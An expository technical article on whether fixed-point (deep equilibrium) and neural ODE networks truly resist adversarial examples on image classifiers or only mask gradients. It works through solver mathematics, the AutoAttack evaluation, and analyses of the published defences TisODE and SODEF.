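# Fixed-Point and Implicit-Depth Networks as Defences Against Adversarial Examples: Telling Real Robustness from Gradient Masking

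## Fixed-point networks, adversarial attacks and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In image recognition, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers described the problem in neural networks in 2013 and have since proposed many defences, but later attacks broke most of them.

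Some defences replace the conventional network's fixed stack of layers with an implicit-depth network, which defines its answer as the solution of an equation. A numerical solver looks for that solution each time the network runs. The two main kinds are the deep equilibrium model (DEQ), whose solver searches for a hidden state that further updates leave unchanged, and the neural ODE, whose solver integrates a differential equation. The hope for robustness comes from an analogy with stable physical systems. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge, and a network whose hidden state settles in the same way might give the same answer after a small change to its input. This is hard to test because the standard attacks rely on the network's derivatives, and a solver can make those derivatives unreliable without making the network more robust.

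### Deep equilibrium models

Take a network in which each layer turns a hidden state $z$, a long list of numbers, into the next one. Now give every layer the same weights, and feed the original input $x$ into every layer alongside the hidden state. The network then repeats a single operation:

$$z_{n+1} = f(z_n, x), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that networks of this sort tend to settle as they get deeper. Each extra layer changes the state less than the one before, and the states approach a point that the layer maps to itself:

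$$z^* = f(z^*, x).$$

This $z^*$ is the fixed point, or equilibrium. A DEQ solves for $z^*$ directly instead of applying a stack of layers, then passes it to a final layer that produces the class scores.

For example, let $f(z, x) = 0.5z + x$ and $x = 1$. Starting from $z = 0$, the states are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is the fixed point because $0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 = 2$. The fixed point depends on $x$ because $x$ is added at every step. If $x$ were added only at the first step, every later step would halve the state, and it would shrink toward zero whatever the input was.

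Plain iteration of this kind converges whenever $f$ is contractive, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor (0.5 in the example). *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives this condition and adds that $K$ iterations equal one pass through a weight-tied network $K$ times as deep as $f$. But ordinary training does not force $f$ to be contractive. Bai and colleagues hypothesised convergence, and their experiments supported it. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, point out that a general DEQ has no guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that the solver will reach it. Monotone DEQs restrict the form of the layer to obtain that guarantee.

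Faster solvers treat the task as root-finding. Define $g(z, x) = f(z, x) - z$, which is zero exactly at a fixed point. Newton's method would use the inverse of the Jacobian of $g$ (the matrix of its partial derivatives) to jump to where $g$ ought to vanish, but computing that inverse for a large hidden state costs too much. Broyden's method keeps a cheap running approximation $B$ of the inverse and updates

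$$z_{n+1} = z_n - \alpha B_n\, g(z_n, x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. After each step it corrects $B$ by comparing how far $z$ moved with how much $g$ changed. In the example, with $B = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$ at the start, the first step goes from 0 to 1, just as plain iteration does. Meanwhile $g$ has dropped from 1 to 0.5, so the method revises $B$ to $-2$, and the second step lands exactly on 2.

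Bai and colleagues stop the solver when the size of $g$ falls below a tolerance or when the step count reaches a cap. A solver that hits the cap returns its current state, whether or not that state is a fixed point. The relative error, which is the size of $f(z, x) - z$ divided by the size of $f(z, x)$, is near zero at a fixed point, so it can be used to check whether the solver has reached one. The states the solver passes through before it stops are called intermediate states.

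Training needs the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights, and an attacker needs its derivative with respect to the input. Backpropagating through every solver step would require storing every step. Bai and colleagues avoid this with the implicit function theorem. Differentiate both sides of $z^* = f(z^*, x)$ with respect to $x$, remembering that $z^*$ itself depends on $x$:

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\frac{dz^*}{dx} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

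Solve for $dz^*/dx$, multiply by the derivative of the loss, and the exact gradient follows:

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}\left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

with both derivatives of $f$ taken at $z^*$. The factor $\partial L/\partial z^*$ is the response of the loss to the final state. The factor $\partial f/\partial x$ is the response of a single application of the layer to the input, with the hidden state held still. The inverse in the middle, where $I$ is the identity matrix, accounts for feedback: a shift in the state passes through the layer again, which shifts the state further, and so on without end. In the example $\partial f/\partial z = 0.5$ and $\partial f/\partial x = 1$, so the formula gives $dz^*/dx = 2$, which is right, since $z^* = 2x$.

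No implementation needs to invert the matrix. The product of the first two factors, written as a column $u$, satisfies a fixed-point equation of its own,

$$u = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} u + \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}\right)^{\!\top},$$

and a second run of a solver finds it. Memory use stays constant however many steps the forward solver took, and in the language-modelling experiments of Bai and colleagues it fell by up to 88%. The formula contains only the end point, with no trace of the route the solver took, and it is correct only if that end point really is a fixed point. Many DEQs train with a cheaper substitute, the unrolled gradient, which comes from running a few more layer steps from the solver's last state and backpropagating through those.

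### Neural ODEs

The neural ODE begins from a different kind of network. In a residual network each layer adds a correction to the state, $h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, \theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ stands for that layer's weights. This has the form of Euler's method, the simplest way to integrate a differential equation, with a step of length one. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, let the layers multiply and the steps shrink until the state follows

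$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = f(h(t), t, \theta).$$

The input sets $h(0)$, and the output is $h(T)$ at some end time $T$. A solver computes $h(T)$ from $h(0)$, evaluating $f$ as many times as it needs to keep its estimated error within a tolerance. The number of evaluations varies with the input and, in the reported experiments, grew during training. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the model had an error rate of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.

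Its gradient also comes from a second solve. The adjoint $a(t) = \partial L/\partial h(t)$ measures how much the loss would change if the state changed at time $t$. It obeys its own differential equation,

$$\frac{da(t)}{dt} = -a(t)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial h},$$

which the solver runs backwards from $T$ to 0, where $a(0)$ gives the gradient at the start of the integration. The equation needs $h(t)$ at every moment, and to save memory the solver recomputes it backwards from $h(T)$ without having stored it. The two passes need not visit the same points. In measurements that Chen and colleagues corrected in 2026, after other researchers found a logging bug, the backward solve made a median of about 0.8 times as many evaluations as the forward one.

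Unlike a DEQ, a neural ODE stops at time $T$ whether or not its state has settled, so designers who want an equilibrium have to build it into the dynamics.

### How attacks search for adversarial examples

A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $s_i$ and picks the class with the highest score. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ with valid pixel values, each within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding value in $x$, that the classifier assigns to a class other than $y$. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

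The basic tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model completely. Each step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\right).$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $P$ then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For example, if a value starts at 100 and may not exceed 108, four upward steps of 2 take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108.

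Much depends on which loss the attack raises. The default is the cross-entropy that networks train on:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, and with finite-precision arithmetic it becomes exactly zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how badly this can mislead an evaluation. One CIFAR-10 model had 81.30% accuracy on clean images and 79.67% under a strong cross-entropy attack, but only 41.16% under the same attack with a different loss. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the cross-entropy attack work again.

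The margin loss, usually called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, avoids the saturation:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -s_y + \max_{i \neq y} s_i.$$

The margin is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, so it is positive exactly when the model errs. It still changes with the scale of the scores, so in principle the same problem can occur. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" means raw scores. These failures can also occur in networks without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting data, caused by extreme confidence and the limits of floating-point numbers. A modified DLR loss overcame them.

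Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a DLR loss aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square, uses only the model's scores and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 deterministic models from published defences, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

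Four of those CIFAR-10 models show how results differ between attacks. Madry and colleagues (2018) trained one of them on images that an attack had already altered, a method called adversarial training. The others are defences by Wang and Zhang (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The figures are percentages of test images that the model still classifies correctly.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
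|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Someone who ran only the cross-entropy attack on the third model would have reported a robust accuracy of 89%, when the true figure was zero. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one shows only that this search, with this loss and budget, didn't find one. Adding attacks can therefore lower the figure but never raise it. In the last row, the combined figure is lower than that of the best single attack because different attacks succeed on different images.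 A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction.

### Gradient masking

A model's gradients are masked when they mislead or stop an attack even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation bound. In the standard reference on the problem, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call gradients "obfuscated" when the design of the defence makes masking inevitable, and they distinguish three ways this happens.

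*Shattered gradients* are gradients that are missing or wrong, either because a defence contains a non-differentiable step or because it is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). This attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

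*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that act at random, by dropping neurons or resizing the image, so the gradient changes from run to run. Averaging it over several runs gives the attacker a useful gradient. Ten runs were enough to reduce the accuracy of one such defence, stochastic activation pruning, to 0% at a bound of 0.031 (about 8/255).

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into the next, which in effect makes it an extremely deep network. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean an image step by step before classifying it. Its designers thought an end-to-end attack impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, and claimed 46% accuracy under attack. BPDA avoided differentiating through the cleaning loop and reduced accuracy to 9%.

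Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The claims of the other two defences held up, and both used forms of adversarial training.

The paper also lists five symptoms that an evaluator can look for:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks. An attack that takes many steps has more chances to succeed, so if it does worse, its search has probably got stuck.
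- Attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. In the table above, Square beats all three gradient attacks on the last model. For thermometer encoding, images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack left 80%.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images. With unlimited changes an attacker can turn any image into anything, so accuracy should reach 0%.
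- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the bound, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger bound does not bring more successes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* records this in one of its undefended networks, where the strength of APGD did not rise steadily with $\varepsilon$.

Any of these signs is good evidence of masking. Their absence is weaker evidence that there is no masking, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

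### How evaluators work now

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes current practice as following the advice Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 (attack adaptively, use varied attacks and verify that they have converged) and running AutoAttack. Results for static models go to RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models there at 8/255, all adversarially trained, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a best of 75.28%. These figures are a useful comparison for any new architecture, and if its claimed accuracy is far higher, the first thing to check is the attack.

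A standard attack can itself be faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) summarises a comparison that scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result among them. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Errors can also favour the attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) corrected a bug in its earlier version that had allowed perturbations ten times too large. The defence combines a network's intermediate layers over several noisy resolutions. The corrected attack still cut the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The defence had appeared robust because of severe gradient masking, which Athalye et al. had described six years earlier.

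### What a solver adds

RobustBench does not accept models that optimise during inference. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) includes implicit layers, such as neural ODEs, in this category. It re-tests nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input and finds that all nine had overstated their robustness. The worst had reported 51.02% but fell to 3.7% when re-tested. According to the paper, such models are hard to attack properly because some iterative procedures are not differentiable, and gradients through the others may vanish or explode over many steps. BPDA also becomes less reliable as the number of steps grows. Inference can take hundreds of times as long, so evaluators may be tempted to cut the attack short.

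Gradient masking also occurs in defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in many small steps. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of these defences because of obfuscated gradients. Evaluators now compute full gradients through the diffusion process, using extra computation to reduce the memory required.

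The risk of gradient masking in implicit-depth networks comes from the same method that saves memory during training, which computes the gradient with a second numerical solve instead of backpropagating through the first. Software for a DEQ or a neural ODE returns this gradient without an error message, but its accuracy depends on the second solve's tolerance. The formula for a DEQ's exact gradient also assumes that the first solve reached a fixed point, which it may not have. In both kinds of network, the number of solver steps can jump between nearby inputs, and neither gradient formula accounts for this.

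Yang and colleagues describe a further difficulty, specific to DEQs. The exact gradient bypasses the intermediate states, so a ready-made attack, applied unchanged to the model's final output, never touches them. They call this setting gray-box because the attacker nominally has the whole model but uses only its last state. A fully white-box test needs an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, with gradients estimated along the solver's path. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a classical evaluator need only ensure that the gradient with respect to the input is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples. This condition often holds for an ordinary feedforward classifier without special effort, but with a solver between input and output, the evaluator has to establish it separately for each model.

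## Working out what a stability argument guarantees

Most implicit-depth defences come with a theoretical reason to expect robustness, which an evaluator can check on paper before running any attack. The check also helps the evaluator interpret the attack results, because a network whose state settles firmly tends to have a small gradient, which can cause gradient masking.

### The attractor argument

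Let $z(t)$ be the hidden state of a neural ODE with $dz/dt = f(z)$. An equilibrium is a state $z^*$ with $f(z^*) = 0$, where the hidden state stops changing. (In a DEQ, $f$ gives the next state instead of the rate of change.) Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, give the usual definitions of stability. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if the state stays within any chosen distance of it for all time, provided it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, a state that starts close enough converges to it. The defences below need convergence, even where their designers write only "Lyapunov-stable". An equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of starting states that converge to it.

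The stronger property holds if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of $f$ at the equilibrium have negative real parts, because a small displacement then dies away exponentially.

In the argument for robustness, a clean image puts the state near such an equilibrium, and an adversarial version puts it at a slightly different point still inside the region of attraction. After a long enough integration, both states reach almost the same point, so the final layer receives almost the same numbers and the predicted class does not change. Yang and colleagues describe the same expectation for DEQs, with the fixed point as the attractor.

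The definition of stability requires only that some positive distance counts as "close enough", and this may be much smaller than the distance an attacker can move the state. It is also a distance between hidden states, whereas the attacker's bound applies to pixels. The two defences described next both put a conventional feature extractor between the pixels and the solver, which can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the state.

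### TisODE

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks of about the same size. Each model has a convolutional feature extractor, a middle block and a linear classifier, and only the middle block differs. After training on clean images and images with random noise, the neural ODE did better under PGD. On MNIST its robust accuracy was 64.7%, against 32.9% for the convolutional network, when PGD could change each pixel by 0.2. At 0.3 the figures were 13.0% and 0.0%. (They counted only images that the models classified correctly before the attack.)

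One argument for the robustness of networks defined by differential equations is that two different solutions of the same equation never meet. If the state is a single number, a solution that starts between two others stays between them, which bounds how far a perturbed output can move. But the two outer solutions may move far apart, and then the bound is useless. If the state has two or more numbers, two curves can't enclose a third, so the argument gives no such bound.

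Yan and colleagues then strengthened the design. In general the gap between two solutions can grow by a factor of up to $e^{KT}$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$ (the most that $f$ can change per unit of change in the state). Since $K$ is hard to control directly, they removed the dependence of $f$ on time. A solution that starts at $z(T')$, a point that another solution reaches at time $T'$, then follows the same path with a head start of $T'$. The two outputs differ by

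$$z(T+T') - z(T) = \int_T^{T+T'} f(z(t))\,dt,$$

which is small if the state hardly moves after time $T$. The time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE) therefore adds a penalty during training on the total movement between $T$ and $2T$.

This derivation covers only perturbed states that lie on the clean image's path. That path is a single curve in a high-dimensional space, and an attacker can push the state off it in any direction. The gain was correspondingly modest, with TisODE's robust accuracy under PGD 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points above that of the plain neural ODE across three image datasets. Yan and colleagues also integrated only to $T = 1$, in ten Euler steps, which gives a state little time to settle.

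### SODEF

In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) objected that TisODE's conditions do not imply stability. If $f$ is zero everywhere, both conditions hold because no solutions meet and no state moves after $T$, but the ODE passes every perturbation through unchanged.

The SODEF defence has three parts. A feature extractor, usually a pretrained network, turns the image into the starting state $z(0)$. An ODE layer, whose $f$ is two fully connected layers, carries the state to $z(T)$, with $T = 5$ in most experiments. A fixed final layer then compares $z(T)$ with one reference vector per class.

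Training is meant to put $z(0)$ near a stable equilibrium. With $J$ for the Jacobian of $f$ at $z(0)$, the design has three conditions, which apply on average over the data and, for the last two, to every row $i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(z(0))\| < c, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[J_{ii}] < 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[|J_{ii}| - \sum_{j \neq i} |J_{ij}|\Big] > 0.$$

The first keeps the starting state almost still, as it would be at an equilibrium. The other two make $J$ diagonally dominant with a negative diagonal, so by a standard theorem every eigenvalue has a negative real part. For example, the matrix with rows $(-3, 1)$ and $(2, -4)$ qualifies because $3 > 1$ and $4 > 2$, and its eigenvalues are $-2$ and $-5$. For a large matrix, checking the rows takes much less computation than finding the eigenvalues.

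Kang and colleagues turn the conditions into penalties in the training loss. The diagonal-dominance penalty sums the margins of all rows, so a large margin in one row can offset a violation in another. However, they plotted the eigenvalues after training, and SODEF's had negative real parts, while many of the plain neural ODE's did not.

The fixed final layer keeps the classes apart. Its reference vectors have length one and point as far apart as possible, so with ten classes the cosine between any two is $-1/9$. Without this separation, equilibria for different classes could lie close together, and each could have only a tiny region of attraction.

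Kang and colleagues also prove that no continuous $f$ can make almost every point of a continuous cloud of features a stable equilibrium. Such an $f$ would be zero throughout an open region, so its Jacobian would be zero there too and have no negative eigenvalues. They instead prove a weaker theorem, that suitable functions exist with at least one stable equilibrium in each class's region. The proof uses $f(z) = -\beta(z - z_l)$ around a chosen point $z_l$ and makes $\beta$ as small as needed. With $\beta = 0.001$ and $T = 5$, this flow would shrink a perturbation by only 0.5%. The theorem therefore shows that the conditions can be met, but it sets no lower limit on how much protection they give.

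The measured results looked far better than TisODE's. The figures below are robust accuracies under 20-step PGD, in per cent.

| Dataset | Bound | No ODE | Plain neural ODE | TisODE | SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 1.82 | 45.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.80 | 55.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 2.39 | 3.36 | 6.82 | 22.35 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, at about 99%, 95% and 88%. But the attack was crude. On both CIFAR datasets the step size was 0.1, as large as the whole bound, so each step could move a pixel by the full permitted amount instead of adjusting it gradually. Kang and colleagues also rescaled the CIFAR pixel values, so 0.1 corresponds to only about 5/255 on the original scale.

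Their smaller experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that stability was not the main source of the gain. A version with a linear ODE layer that is stable by construction had a robust accuracy of 29.2%. Replacing the stable ODE layer with an unconstrained one lowered this to 18.8%, but replacing the fixed final layer with a trainable one lowered it to 5.6%. A network with the fixed final layer and no ODE reached 20.5%.

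Kang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks. Images made by PGD on a ResNet-18 without any ODE reduced SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 34%, well below the 55.59% that remained after PGD on SODEF itself. They acknowledge gradient masking as a possible reason. For the linear version, attacking the model directly worked better than transferring images to it. The linear version therefore doesn't show this sign of gradient masking, but that result doesn't extend to the models in the table.

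### When the input sets the starting state

A neural ODE with a one-number state shows how stability can hide a gradient. Take

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3,$$

and let the two classes correspond to its two stable equilibria, $+1$ and $-1$. The derivative of the right-hand side is $1 - 3z^2$, which equals $-2$ at both, so nearby states converge quickly. There is a third equilibrium at 0, where the derivative is $+1$ and states move away. Every positive start ends near $+1$ and every negative start near $-1$, so the decision boundary is at $z(0) = 0$.

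The equation has an exact solution, which can be differentiated with respect to the starting state $z_0$:

$$z(T) = \frac{z_0 e^T}{\sqrt{1 + z_0^2(e^{2T} - 1)}}, \qquad \frac{dz(T)}{dz_0} = \frac{e^T}{\left(1 + z_0^2(e^{2T} - 1)\right)^{3/2}}.$$

Suppose a clean image gives $z_0 = 0.1$, and the attacker can shift the starting state by 0.11, to $-0.01$.

| $T$ | $z(T)$ from 0.1 | Derivative at 0.1 | $z(T)$ from −0.01 |
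|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 0.596 | 3.9 | −0.074 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.045 | −0.829 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.000002 | −1.000 |

The shift changes the class at every value of $T$. Longer integration brings the state closer to its equilibrium and makes the derivative tiny, but the boundary stays 0.1 away from the clean input. The example also satisfies the TisODE conditions, since its solutions never meet and the state moves by only 0.002 between $T = 5$ and $T = 10$.

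Sensitivity remains high on the boundary itself, where the derivative is $e^T$, about 148 at $T = 5$ and 22,000 at $T = 10$. Longer integration makes this spike in sensitivity taller and narrower. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, found this pattern in trained networks. They measured the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which the flow stretches small differences in the input, for two quite different neural ODEs that separate two crescents of points in the plane. In both, the largest exponents formed a ridge that closely followed the decision boundary.

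Kuehn and Wöhrer then added a penalty on large exponents to the training loss. When the penalty covered the whole integration, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the classification regions stayed nearly the same because the final layer compensated. As in the one-number example, sensitivity changed while the boundary barely moved. When the penalty covered only the early part of the integration, the strip of low-confidence predictions between the classes widened. They report better robustness with this early penalty, though only on this two-dimensional problem.

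A small derivative does not by itself stop PGD, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. In the example the derivative is positive for every $z_0$ and every $T$, so in exact arithmetic one signed step of 0.11 takes the state from 0.1 to $-0.01$ and succeeds, even at $T = 10$. The attack fails only when rounding or solver error is larger than the derivative. Attacks that use the gradient's size are less reliable. Extending the tangent line at 0.1 until it reaches zero gives an estimated distance to the boundary of 22 at $T = 5$ and about 485,000 at $T = 10$, although the true distance is 0.1.

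The adjoint method, which recomputes the state backwards from the end point, makes the numerical error worse. At $T = 12$ the state is about two billionths short of 1, and single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Integrated backwards, it stays at 1 instead of returning to 0.1, and the computed derivative is 1,000 times too small. Its sign is still right in this one-number example, but in a network with thousands of state values such errors can change the signs of many gradient components. Huang, Yu and colleagues found that loose tolerances in adaptive solvers can have a similar effect in a different stabilised network (*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, 2020).

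SODEF's results fit this account. Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 models with different integration times. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image to 0.5, rather than limiting the change to each pixel. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | $T=1$ | $T=5$ | $T=7$ | $T=8$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.10 | 95.05 | 94.92 | 95.10 | 95.02 |
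| APGD, cross-entropy | 3.52 | 8.59 | 73.05 | 92.41 | 92.67 |
| APGD, DLR | 8.20 | 9.49 | 71.06 | 92.19 | 91.80 |
| FAB | 26.95 | 95.05 | 94.92 | 95.10 | 95.02 |
| Square | 73.95 | 80.30 | 81.30 | 80.86 | 85.55 |
| All four | 0.10 | 3.34 | 24.22 | 80.16 | 82.81 |

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the longer time for convergence. But between $T = 5$ and $T = 8$, accuracy rises by more than 80 points under both APGD attacks and by about half a point under Square, which uses no gradients. If the decision boundary had moved away from the images, Square should have become much less successful too. Square was never a strong attack on these models, so its steady success rate is limited evidence about the boundary. From $T = 8$ on, however, it succeeds on more images than any of the gradient attacks, which is a standard symptom of gradient masking.

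The same symptom appears when SODEF is attached to an adversarially trained network, a combination that other researchers later re-tested. With perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, adding SODEF raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76%. Accuracy rose by 29 points under FAB but only 3 under Square. Square, the weakest of the four attacks on the original network, became the strongest on the new one.

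Stability can also fail to prevent misclassification when there is only one equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two state values, one of which decays as $e^{-t}$ and the other as $e^{-5t}$, so every state converges to zero. If the initial state $(0, 1)$ is perturbed to $(0.01, 1)$, the first value is about 30 times the second by $t = 2$, because the second decays much faster. A linear classifier that relies on the direction of the state can then switch class. This is why SODEF needs separate equilibria for different classes.

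Even when the equilibria are separate, the regions of attraction have to match the classes. In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue that existing stability conditions leave the two mismatched. They say SODEF pulls perturbed inputs towards individual clean examples, when the inputs only need to reach the correct class's region. They propose training the regions of attraction and the classifier together. If they are right, an evaluator needs to know the distance from an image to the edge of the correct region, which the eigenvalues at an equilibrium do not give.

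### When the input enters at every step

A DEQ's layer receives $x$ at every step of the solve, so an adversarial change to $x$ affects every step. Yang and colleagues point out that the distortion of each state comes from both the distortion of the previous state and the altered input to the current step.

Suppose $f(z, x) = Lz + x$, where $L$ lies between 0 and 1, and an attacker raises $x$ by 0.1. If the solves for the original and perturbed inputs both start from zero and $L = 0.5$, the gap between their states is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it approaches 0.2. With $L = 0.9$, it approaches 1. Both solves converge, but to different equilibria, because changing $x$ changes the equation. Stability would correct a disturbance to the hidden state during a solve, but it doesn't undo this change in the equilibrium.

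For any contractive layer there is a limit on how far the equilibrium can move. Let $L$ be its contraction factor, the most by which it can multiply the distance between two states, and let $\ell$ be the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. If $z^*$ and $\tilde z^*$ are the equilibria for $x$ and $\tilde x$, then

$$\|z^* - \tilde z^*\| = \|f(z^*, x) - f(\tilde z^*, \tilde x)\| \le L\,\|z^* - \tilde z^*\| + \ell\,\|x - \tilde x\|.$$

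Moving the first term on the right to the other side gives

$$\|z^* - \tilde z^*\| \le \frac{\ell}{1 - L}\,\|x - \tilde x\|.$$

At $L = 0.9$ the equilibrium can move by ten times the input sensitivity $\ell$ for each unit of change in the input, and at $L = 0.99$ by a hundred times. Proving only that $L < 1$ shows that the equilibrium exists and that plain iteration finds it. Any conclusion about robustness also requires the size of $\ell/(1-L)$, the sensitivity of the final layer and the margin between the class scores. Some training methods enforce a small bound on the equilibrium's sensitivity, which can support a certificate.

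Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, prove a sharper version of this bound. They replace $L$ with a one-sided constant, which for a state of one number is the layer's largest signed slope in $z$. For $f(z, x) = -2z + x$, plain iteration diverges because each step doubles the error. But the slope is $-2$, so the bound is $1/(1+2)$, and the equilibrium $z^* = x/3$ moves by exactly a third of the change in $x$. Poor convergence under plain iteration therefore does not prove high sensitivity either.

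Jafarpour and colleagues measure distances by the largest change in any single entry, which matches the usual per-pixel attack. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so a bound that looks tight in Euclidean distance may still let the state move a long way.

If the layer is not contractive, such a bound need not hold. For example, plain iteration of $f(z, x) = \tanh(2z) + x$ from $z = 0$ settles near 0.97 when $x = 0.01$ and near $-0.97$ when $x = -0.01$. The exact gradient at $x = 0.01$ is about 1.2, which predicts a movement of 0.024 between these inputs, but the actual movement is 1.94. The gradient formula is correct for the equilibrium that the solver found, but it does not account for the jump to another one.

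### Attacking a normally trained DEQ

Yang and colleagues tested the attractor argument directly. They trained a DEQ with about 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, following a published recipe that penalises the layer's Jacobian to keep the solve stable. It classified 92.53% of clean images correctly. A ready-made ten-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

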